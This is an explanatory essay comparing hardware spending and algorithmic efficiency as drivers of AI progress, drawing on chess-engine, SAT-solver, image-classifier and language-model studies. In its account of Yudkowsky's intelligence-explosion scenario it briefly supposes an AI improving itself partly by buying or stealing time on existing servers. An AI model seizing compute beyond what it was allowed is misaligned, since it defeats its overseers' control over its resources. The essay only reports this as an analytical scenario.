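# Capital and compute versus algorithmic advances as the limit on AI progress

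## The two views and the terms needed to compare them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve for two broad reasons. Developers spend more on the computing hardware that trains and runs them, and researchers get more out of that hardware through better learning algorithms, more efficient code and better training data. Both inputs have grown quickly at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing used to train the leading language models grows about fivefold a year. By most estimates collected in Epoch AI's newsletter, better software also cuts the computing needed for a given result several-fold each year.

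Researchers, company executives and forecasters disagree about whether hardware or ideas limit the pace of AI progress. If hardware is the limit, AI can improve no faster than companies can raise money, make chips and connect power, and a government can follow progress by counting chips. If ideas are the limit, AI could improve sharply in existing data centres, and rules based on hardware would not cover that improvement.

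### From a dollar to a FLOP

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train, test or run a model, or the hardware that does them. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. Capital is money from revenue, investors or lenders. It pays for chips, data centres, power, data and staff, so only part of it goes to compute.

Suppose an investor puts a dollar into OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI spends it on compute. The dollar does not usually buy a chip. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026); they rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The dollar therefore buys a share of a chip-hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula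 for the last step:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600 seconds) × price per chip-hour

The Nvidia H800, a chip sold in China, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Chips are often idle while data is moved to them, so Denain and Wu assume that ordinary training reaches 15% to 35% of the peak, and that the chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% and $2, a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs around $225 million. These assumptions fit 2024 and 2025 better than late 2026. Even for those years, a dollar buys nearly five times as much compute at the best ends of the two ranges as at the worst, which is a reason to be careful with any argument that treats spending and compute as the same thing.

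A developer can also increase training compute without adding chips by training for longer. In its work on the length of training runs, Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. It expects this source of growth to run out because runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense.

A lab divides its compute among three competing uses. The final training run produces the model that the company releases. Experimental compute goes to trial runs at various scales, tests of new ideas and unreleased models. Inference compute runs trained models, mostly for customers but increasingly as research assistants inside the lab. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu estimate that the final run took only 9.6% of OpenAI's roughly $5 billion of R&D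 compute spending in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. These figures cover only three companies, and they measure spending. Experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so the final run's share of operations is probably higher. A lab that is short of compute may train a smaller model, run fewer experiments or turn customers away, and these choices slow progress in different ways.

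### What counts as better software

Eth and Davidson, whose argument for software comes below, use "software" for nearly everything except the hardware. This includes algorithmic advances, code-level advances and data improvements. An algorithmic advance changes what the model computes or how it learns. The standard example is the move from the LSTM, an older neural network that reads text one step at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A code-level advance gets more from the same hardware without changing the method. For example, engineers who rewrite a routine so that utilisation rises from 25% to 35% get 40% more operations for each dollar. Data improvements include filtering out bad text, generating practice problems and building simulated tasks for a model to learn from. Measured "algorithmic" gains often include gains from better data, because the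 usual measurement methods cannot separate the two.

Code-level work is hard to classify because its category depends on the unit of input. The engineers' 40% looks like more compute if an analyst counts FLOP, but like better software if the analyst counts chip-hours or dollars. Two analysts can therefore agree on what happened in a lab and still report different shares for hardware and software.

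Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a new method reaches last year's test score with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which expresses both inputs in one unit. A lab using the new method gets the performance that the old method would reach with three times the compute.

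The unit has limits. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. This makes an existing capability much cheaper but, as Epoch AI points out in its newsletter, does not by itself give a lab capabilities beyond the large model's. Some improvements are also hard to express as saved compute. OpenAI made ChatGPT by adapting an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold an informative conversation, and it isn't obvious how much extra compute that change was worth.

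### The case for compute and capital

The best-known statement of this case is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The essay starts from the exponential fall in the cost of computation. Sutton argues that researchers plan as though the available compute were constant, so they build their own knowledge of the problem into the program. This helps at first, but over a slightly longer period much more compute becomes available. The hand-built knowledge then becomes an obstacle, and a more general method that can use the extra compute overtakes it.

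Sutton finds this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In 1997, a chess program that relied on deep search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

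Sutton's essay is about which algorithms last, though people sometimes misread it as saying that algorithms don't matter. The two methods he recommends, search and learning, are themselves algorithms, and somebody had to find versions that worked. He gives no measurements and picks his cases with hindsight, so the essay supports a claim about a long-run tendency much better than one about what holds a lab back this year.

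Sutton's argument also relies on computation getting cheaper, whereas recent growth in training compute has come more from higher spending. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, note that computation per dollar has tended to double about every two years, while the compute used to train notable AI systems has doubled about every six months since around 2010. Longer training runs explain some of the gap, but most of the rest must come from larger budgets, so capital may itself be a limit.

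Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has repeatedly made the business version of the case in 2026. Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win* paraphrased his view that the lab with the most compute will win if models keep improving fast and roughly in step across the leading labs. The argument depends on that condition, because when every lab soon has much the same methods, they can differ mainly in hardware. This is a claim about which lab wins rather than what limits the speed of all of them, so it could be true even if better methods had produced most of the field's progress.

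In the transcript of that talk, published as *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026), Brockman says that the field's landmark results follow an "incredibly smooth deterministic path of more compute being poured into them", and that when a model fails to improve with scale as expected, the cause has been a bug or a mathematical mistake. Compute shortages also shape OpenAI's decisions. In an earlier interview, also titled *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz asked why the company had dropped video generation. Brockman answered that it lacked the compute even for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems.

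This evidence comes from Brockman, who knows a leading lab from the inside but also has a very large hardware bill to justify. OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026, much of it for infrastructure. The shortage is also partly a choice. A company that uses half its compute to serve customers could move some of it to research, but it would lose revenue that would have paid for more chips. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman calls the company "so compute bottlenecked", but he later says that safety, security and alignment (making a model do what people intend) are also "becoming almost the bottleneck to development".

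### The case for algorithms

The opposing view begins with I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, which could design still better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". On this view, the supply of intelligence limits progress. Good's argument applies whether the improved machine is a better program or a better computer.

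Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the idea as a question about rates of return, asking whether each improvement an AI makes to AI enables a larger one. He compares this with a nuclear pile, where the chain reaction grows only if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron. Self-improvement would accelerate if returns hold up, but would die out if every equal step in performance takes exponentially more work. Yudkowsky leans towards high returns, partly because human evolution did not need exponentially more time to produce each large gain in intelligence. In his fast scenario the AI improves "without the need to build new chip factories first", but it may do so by buying or stealing time on existing servers as well as by rewriting its own code, so the scenario isn't purely one of software improvement.

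To isolate the effect of software, Eth and Davidson ask whether AI progress would still accelerate if AI systems could carry out every part of AI research but the amount of hardware stayed constant. They think it plausibly would. They estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months and has probably grown faster than the research effort behind it, which suggests that returns to research are not falling too quickly for AI systems to keep accelerating their own improvement. They accept that scale has mattered a great deal, and describe GPT-3 as basically a larger GPT-2. They also acknowledge that fixed hardware limits how many experiments can run at once and that each new model takes months to train, but they expect workarounds for both obstacles.

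The weak point is that their rates of efficiency gain come from years when researchers' compute was also growing very fast. The dispute is over whether the same researchers, or a million artificial ones, would have found those gains with a fixed stock of chips.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Much of the argument between the two camps comes from using evidence about one question to answer another. The questions are how much each input contributed to past progress, which input limits progress now, and whether one can replace the other.

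Growth accounting addresses past contributions. Say that training compute grows 4 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 3 times, which is Epoch AI's figure from a widely used 2024 study of language models. Effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12 times. Because the factors multiply, analysts divide up the credit in logarithms, which add:

compute's share = ln 4 ÷ ln 12 = 1.39 ÷ 2.48 = 56%

Efficiency accounts for the other 44%. This split depends heavily on the estimate of efficiency growth, which is uncertain. The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is now 10 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Compute's share falls to 38% at 10 times a year, and ranges from 67% at 2 times to 26% at 50 times. The same growth in hardware can therefore look like the main source of progress or a minor one.

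Even a better estimate would not fully separate the two inputs, because each depends partly on the other. Researchers find efficient methods by running experiments, so some of the 44% attributed to algorithms depended on compute. Better models also bring in money that can buy compute, so some of the 56% attributed to compute depended on algorithms. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, while its data-centre capacity grew about as fast. The company says it commits capital as demand appears.

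A binding constraint is the input whose shortage sets the pace of progress, so adding more of it speeds progress while adding more of the other inputs does little. Suppose a lab's researchers have designed 100 experiments for the month, but its chips can run only 60. If the lab hires people who design another 50, no more promising than the first 100, it still runs 60. If it rents chips for ten more experiments, it runs 70, so compute is its binding constraint. Suppose a second lab has the same growth history and the same 56% accounting share, and has also designed 100 experiments, but has enough chips to run 140. It gains nothing from more chips until its researchers design more experiments. Because the accounting share is the same in both labs, it can't be used to determine which one should hire.

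Replacement matters when the first lab looks for a way around its shortage of chip time. A code-level advance that halves the chip time per experiment would let it run 120 experiments instead of 60, and designs would then be scarce. Researchers who got better at spotting failures in advance could fill the 60 places with stronger candidates. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, and a value near zero means that a lab needs both in nearly fixed proportion. How tightly a constraint binds today doesn't determine how much ingenuity it would take to overcome it, or whether any amount would be enough. Brockman's remarks are mostly about what binds now, while Eth and Davidson mostly ask about replacement, so both could be right.

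### What a good test looks like

Records of released models are a poor guide to binding and replacement, because compute, methods and data all changed from one model to the next. In an example from Epoch AI's newsletter, they cannot show what would have happened if OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with ten times the compute and the same techniques. A good test varies one input while holding the other fixed. Researchers can train models with the old method and the new one, each with a small and a large amount of compute, and compare the four results. This also shows whether the new method's advantage depends on scale.

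Such a comparison fixes the compute used to train the model but not the compute used to find the method. A team may need thousands of trial runs to find a recipe that halves the compute needed for training. To test whether better algorithms can substitute for more compute, an experimenter has to count those trials, or give researchers a fixed amount of compute for experiments and see how much progress they make. Few labs have a commercial reason to do this at full scale. Chess is an easier starting point because old programs usually run on new computers, new programs can run on old ones, and the programs can play each other.

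## Chess programs and image classifiers, where hardware and software were measured apart

Most early attempts to measure the contributions of hardware and software separately used chess programs, logic problems and image classifiers. They are now mainly of historical interest, because the systems were far smaller than today's. AlexNet, the image classifier that started the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, according to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022). That much compute costs about a dollar on a rented H800, and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is some 200 million times larger.

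### Estimates from historical records

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, surveyed Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once), game playing, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Where the records mixed hardware and algorithmic progress, Grace subtracted an estimate of the hardware contribution from the total improvement.

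Grace could only roughly separate hardware's contribution to chess progress from software's. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%. The best programs had gained around 50 points a year for four decades, but estimates of how many points a doubling of computer speed adds varied widely. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved its tests to machines with processors twice as fast, and the average rating rose 120 points. The new machines also had four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and after allowing for those, Grace could attribute only 0 to 30 points to the faster processors. Posters on chess forums put the value of a doubling at 60 points. If computers double in speed every two years, hardware explains 30 of the 50 points gained each year at 60 points a doubling, but only 10 at 20 points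 a doubling.

Grace attributed about half of the progress in both chess and Go to hardware. In the areas that allowed a comparison, algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware, or a third to a half of the total. The evidence for mixed integer programming, a technique for planning problems such as scheduling production, was better than the chess records, because a tester had apparently run successive versions of one commercial program on the same hardware. The program's speed roughly doubled each year. The physics figures were weaker, because they came from a report that argued for more spending on simulation and probably picked fast-improving examples. The factoring evidence gave no clear split between hardware and algorithms. Grace advised readers to treat many of the estimates as optimistic, because people tend to keep and publish records for problems where they are making progress.

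Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found a much larger role for hardware. They collected 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and fitted a line to their Elo ratings against the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with 242 more Elo points, or 73 per doubling, and compute statistically explained 88% of the variation in ratings. The equivalent figure was 49% for Go and between 73% and 94% for weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In all five fields, steady improvement needed exponentially more compute.

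The 88% does not measure how much of the progress hardware caused, because programs and computers improved over the same sixty years. In a fit that contains only compute, any software improvement that arrived alongside faster machines looks like an effect of the machines. Grace had noticed a similar problem in a 1991 book on computer chess, whose estimate of the value of hardware implied roughly no software progress between 1978 and 1989. Thompson and colleagues answer that their causal claim comes from experiments in each field, such as running a weather model for twice as long to see whether the forecast improves. Those experiments show that compute helps, but not how much of the historical gain came from it. Thompson and colleagues also concede that the argument may be weaker for chess after 1997, when the cost of the computers in use fell.

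### Old programs on new computers, and the reverse

Swapping the parts avoids this problem. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered a prize of up to $10,000 for a pair of matches. In one match, an old program runs on its own old computer, and the experimenter cuts the new program's compute until the two are equally strong. In the other, the new program runs on its own new computer, and the experimenter raises the old program's compute until it catches up. The first match measures how much better software has become at the job the old program was built for. The second also counts the work programmers have done to exploit bigger machines. In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new program needs 1% of the old computer's compute in the first match, and the old program needs 10,000 times the new computer's compute in the second.

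Hippke (2020) had already done part of this experiment in *Measuring hardware overhang*, limiting Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, to the number of positions that older computers could search. The results suggested that it would have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994, whereas IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat him in 1997. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) reran the experiment more carefully and moved the home-computer date to 1997. The programs that home computers ran at the time did not reach that level until about 2006, so the gain from better software matched roughly ten years of hardware progress.

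Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, ran a similar test with a real handicap. The new program Komodo 8, running on a smartphone, played a leading program from 2006 running on a desktop computer about 50 times faster. Komodo won four games and drew two. Six games is a very small sample, and Silver's employer, ChessBase, was selling Komodo, but such a lopsided result is hard to reconcile with the claim that chess programs had improved only because computers had.

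Hippke's rerun also explains why estimates of the value of a doubling differed. The first halving of Stockfish 8's compute, from about 17 million positions a move, lowered its Elo rating by 14 points, while the last, to about 4,000 positions a move, lowered it by 335. Other tests point the same way. In *Elo points gain from doubling time*, a thread on the TalkChess forum, one tester reported that doubling Komodo's thinking time added 90 points starting from 3 seconds a move and 70 starting from 30. *The New Chess World Champion* puts the value at about 30 points per doubling, down from 50 a decade earlier. Compute therefore limited a program much more when it could search only a few thousand positions than when it could search millions.

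*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) tested Rebel 6.0, from a family of programs that had been among the strongest in the 1990s, against a current Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the match could not show how much more compute it needed to match Stockfish. Hippke then compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. Over those eight years, a good home processor became about 8 times faster at running the program (three doublings). Software improved more, since the 2013 version needed 32 times the compute (five doublings) to match the 2021 version.

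Eight times the compute gave the old version 189 points. On equal hardware, the gap between the versions was 379 points on one rating list and 631 in Stockfish's own tests. Those gaps measure only the software gain, so the total gain is the gap plus the 189 points from hardware. Hardware's share is then 189 out of 568 points, or a third, using the rating list, and 23% using Stockfish's own tests. Hippke's estimate of 30% to 50% is too high because it treats the software gain as the total. All the games were very fast, at 30 seconds or less, and slower games might give a different split.

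*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) provides the most complete swap of hardware and software. It ran old and new logic solvers on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems the best solver of each generation solved.

| | Best solver from 1996–2003 | Best solver from 2016–2019 |
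|---|---|---|
| Computer from 1999 | 73 | 106 |
| Computer from 2019 | 93 | 195 |

Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. New software alone added 33 problems and new hardware alone added 20, but the two together added 122. The other 69 problems needed both, so any division of them between hardware and software is arbitrary. The exact counts mean little because they depend on the time limit and on a problem set chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard. But twenty years of hardware improvements took Grasp, one of the old solvers, only from 73 problems to 76, while the same improvements added at least 80 problems for every new solver.

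### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Image classifiers brought the question closer to modern AI, because they are neural networks that learn from data and most of their cost is in training. The usual test was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, fixed the target at AlexNet's own accuracy. On 79.1% of the test images, the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. They then trained later networks, mostly from public code, and stopped counting when each one reached the target:

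training compute = FLOP per image × images per pass through the data × number of passes

Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed fell by half about every 16 months. The total reduction since 2012 was 4.3-fold with GoogLeNet in 2014, 25-fold with ShuffleNet by 2018, and 44-fold with EfficientNet in 2019.

For hardware, Hernandez and Brown used the original rate of Moore's law, a doubling every two years, which gives an 11-fold gain over the same seven years. This figure comes from a trend rather than recorded chip prices, but the rate matches the two-year doubling of computation per dollar that Eth and Davidson cite. Measured on a logarithmic scale, better algorithms account for 61% of the combined saving and cheaper computing for 39%.

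Algorithmic gains look smaller next to the growth in the compute that developers actually used. Amodei and Hernandez had earlier estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Moore's law accounts for about 8-fold of that, and Hernandez and Brown attribute the rest to more spending and the use of more chips at once. They multiply the 300,000 by the 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for only 20% of that rise. Algorithms had improved faster than chips became cheaper, but spending had grown much faster than either.

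The 44-fold figure is also imprecise. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and the measured gain would have been 30-fold if its developers had stopped there. A smoother schedule for adjusting the later networks during training often changed their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. Counting FLOP also leaves out code-level advances and cheaper cloud computing. Hernandez and Brown found a 10-fold reduction in the FLOP needed to match ResNet-50, a more accurate network, while entrants in a public contest cut the cost of reaching about the same accuracy 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60.

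The choice of target matters even more. Early networks can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, so later algorithms seem to save little. They may never reach a hard one, so the saving looks enormous. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that this choice could change the estimated pace of progress about tenfold. They therefore used the published results of 124 image classifiers at whatever size and accuracy their developers had chosen, and fitted an equation that predicts accuracy from training compute, the number of training images and the year. The part for compute is:

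effective compute (log scale) = constant + 0.159 × years since 2012 + 0.154 × ln(training compute)

With these values, a year of better algorithms has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.159 ÷ 0.154), or about 2.8. The headline estimate is that the compute needed for a given accuracy halves every nine months. This is a slightly lower gain of about 2.5-fold a year, close to the threefold figure for language models.

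The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, a halving every nine months gives a saving of about 650-fold, but the slow end of the interval gives only 10-fold and the fast end about 2 million-fold. The data are therefore compatible with algorithms that only kept pace with Moore's law, and also with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. The interval is probably wide partly because later classifiers usually had more compute too, a problem that also affects the chess records.

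Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how much algorithms, compute and data each contributed to the improvement from one classifier to another. They changed the year (a proxy for algorithms), compute and data one at a time, in every possible order, and averaged the effect of each. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, they attributed 65% of the improvement to algorithms and 35% to compute. From AlexNet to ViT-H/14, a much larger network built on the transformer, they attributed about 44% each to algorithms and compute, and the remaining 12% to data.

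### What the old hardware could have supported

These studies establish that later methods reach an old result with much less compute. AlexNet is a good reason to doubt that researchers could have reached the same result years earlier with better ideas alone.

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error rate of about 15%, when everyone else was at about 25%. Its basic method was old. In a 2013 email that Grace quotes, Yann LeCun, who had been training networks of this kind since the 1980s, called it "my good old convolutional net" with a few tricks. He credited its success to "a ridiculously efficient implementation on GPUs", the graphics chips developed for video games. This implementation let the team train a network in about a week on a single machine, and they spent eight months trying out tricks and settings. That is enough time for about 35 such runs on one machine, but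 only three if each run had taken ten weeks. The chips and the code that exploited them thus gave the team the compute to find its recipe as well as to train the final network.

Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold figure starts from AlexNet, so it excludes the gains that made AlexNet possible. They note that it therefore probably understates algorithmic progress, since earlier methods might have needed vastly more compute to match AlexNet. Their rough guess is that the first arrival of a new capability could represent a gain of 100-fold or more. But the figure also excludes the compute used to discover better algorithms. EfficientNet's developers relied on architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs, and the 44-fold figure does not count the compute for that search. Chess comparisons also leave out compute used during development. Christiano warned that developers had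 used large computers to play through huge numbers of games and work out endgames, and that a modern program still uses the resulting knowledge when it runs on an old machine.

Only some later methods would have helped on old hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a 2022 experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy added modern techniques to a network that LeCun and colleagues had published in 1989. The error rate fell by more than half with no extra compute or data, so researchers in 1989 could have used those techniques if they had known them. Karpathy also tried a miniature version of the transformer design behind ViT-H/14, with the same compute as the 1989 network. It performed poorly, so anyone who had thought of that design in 1989 would have had little reason to keep it.

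## Language models from 2012 to 2023 and where their efficiency gains came from

The transformer performed poorly at the scale of a 1989 network, but it became the standard design for language models once developers had far more compute. In the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress in the field, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, or about threefold a year. Later experiments suggest that most of this gain also depends on scale and is available only to developers who train with very large amounts of compute.

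### An estimate from 231 published models

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers score it by its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 5.3 is equivalent to guessing among about 200 equally likely tokens.

Ho and colleagues collected published models from 2012 to 2023 with scores on at least one of three standard sets of text. For 231 of them they had the loss, the publication date, the number of parameters (the values that a model adjusts as it learns) and the number of tokens in the training data. They then fitted an equation of this form:

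loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

Effective parameters are the actual parameters multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the publication date, and effective data is defined the same way, with its own factor. If a 2020 model performs as well as a 2016 model that has three times as many parameters, the factor for parameters has tripled. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so multiplying the gains in the two factors gives the gain in effective compute.

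In the preferred version of the equation, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The 22,000-fold figure extends this kind of trend over nine years and is very sensitive to the halving time. It corresponds to a halving every 7.5 months, while 8.4 months gives about 7,400-fold, 14.3 months about 190-fold, and 4.5 months about 17 million-fold.

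Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years, so on a logarithmic scale it accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues also compared pairs of models and attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to larger models and datasets, and the rest to algorithms. They used the averaging method that Erdil and Besiroglu had applied to image classifiers.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" calls the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation, because no pair of models in its data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. It also warns that new methods and larger budgets usually arrived together, as in the chess records, and that its estimate includes any gains from better training text.

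The equation also assumes that all labs in a given year have equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some labs have better algorithms than others, and that labs decide how much to train partly based on how good their algorithms are. Suppose that better-funded labs have both the largest datasets and the best algorithms. The fit then attributes their models' whole advantage to data. This makes extra data look more valuable than it is, so a year of better algorithms looks equivalent to only a little extra data, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low.

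The error can also go the other way, making algorithmic progress look too fast. A lab with much better algorithms may have little reason to collect a huge dataset because it can lead the market without one, which makes data look less useful than it is. Whitfill simulated both cases, using the dates and dataset sizes of real models. When the true rate of progress was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% if data and algorithm quality had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% if the correlation was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much Whitfill assumed labs differ.

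Whitfill leans towards the second case. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed give an exponent β of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. Taken at face value, these figures mean Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Efficiency would have grown by 13% a year instead of threefold, and the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold. One of the researchers behind the original estimate, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

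But the ninefold correction is probably much too large, because the two exponents come from different equations. Text is never fully predictable, so the experimenters' equation includes a constant for the loss that no model can remove. Ho and colleagues mostly left this constant out, which makes loss appear to fall more slowly with both data and time. Their estimate of progress is the ratio of those two effects, so much of the distortion should cancel, and they report that restoring the constant did not change the halving time in practice. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and recommends experiments that vary the algorithm or the compute directly.

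### Changing one component at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, results revised in 2026), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started with a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how many times more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3. This factor is the newer component's compute-equivalent gain.

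Most of the efficiency gains were small. A newer activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, improved efficiency 1.17-fold, and a newer way of representing word order improved it 1.44-fold. Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it, which makes training more stable, gave a 1.87-fold gain. Newer schedules for shrinking the training adjustments over time gave a gain of less than 1.05-fold.

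Multiplying the gains measured separately for each change since the first transformers predicted a combined gain of about 3.5-fold, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all of those changes at once, they measured only 1.33-fold. With the earlier move from the LSTM to the transformer included, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Swapping components one at a time overstates what each contributed, because an old component does badly among new ones that engineers have tuned to work together. The researchers compare this to a Model T engine, which would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T.

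Some innovations were hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers. These were a twofold gain from mixture of experts, which activates only a few parts of a large network for each token; a threefold gain from better datasets; and a 1.6-fold gain from better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9-fold gain gives a total of 76-fold, about 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

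### Why the transformer's advantage grows with compute

The tests at a loss of 5.3 used only about 10¹⁵ FLOP per model. To see what happens at larger scales, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. An LSTM carries forward a fixed-size memory as it reads. A transformer uses attention, which lets each token draw directly on all the earlier tokens in the passage. It can also process a whole passage at once during training, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. The comparison leaves out the benefit of parallel processing because it counts FLOP rather than time.

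For each design, the part of the loss above an assumed minimum of 1.9 fell as training compute, C, rose. It fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, C^(−0.089) for a transformer with components from around 2017, and C^(−0.093) for the modern transformer. The last two exponents were close enough for Gundlach and colleagues to treat the smaller changes between the two transformers as equally useful at every scale.

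The difference between 0.067 and 0.089 looks minor, but it makes the transformer a scale-dependent innovation, meaning one whose compute-equivalent gain grows with compute. Suppose an old method uses compute C and a new one uses compute K:

old method: loss above the minimum = A × C^(−a)

new method: loss above the minimum = B × K^(−b)

To find how much compute the new method needs for the same result, set the two losses equal and solve for K:

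K = (B ÷ A)^(1/b) × C^(a/b)

The gain is the old method's compute divided by the new method's:

gain = C ÷ K = (A ÷ B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

The gain is the same at every scale if a equals b, and grows as C^(1 − a/b) if b is greater than a. The measured values are 0.067 for a and 0.089 for b, which give an exponent of 0.247, so the transformer's advantage grows 1.8-fold with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

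Analysts usually know K, the compute the new model used, and the gain grows as K^(b/a − 1), or K^0.328 with these exponents. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the older-style transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 5.9-fold (7.9 ÷ 1.33). Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the budget of a large model in 2023, which is 13 million times as much. Raising 13 million to the power of 0.328 gives about 216, so the gain at the 2023 budget is 5.9 × 216, or roughly 1,300-fold. The two designs are the same at both budgets, so the larger gain comes only from the increase in compute.

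### How to divide compute between parameters and data

The other scale-dependent innovation was a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text. The same compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to train a larger model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow at roughly similar rates. By their equation, the same developer would use 2.8 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much text. The field named this rule after Chinchilla, the model DeepMind trained with it.

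Gundlach and colleagues used DeepMind's published equation, not new training runs, to calculate the benefit of switching rules. By their calculation, the switch reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and about 18 at 10²⁴ FLOP. The saving grows because the Kaplan rule gets further from the best division as compute budgets increase.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that nobody corrected the rule until 2022 because the mistake mattered little before training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. On this account, growth in compute made the discovery possible and worthwhile.

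Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction for the 2023 budget combines the two transitions with the smaller changes.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the Kaplan rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes treated as equally useful at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

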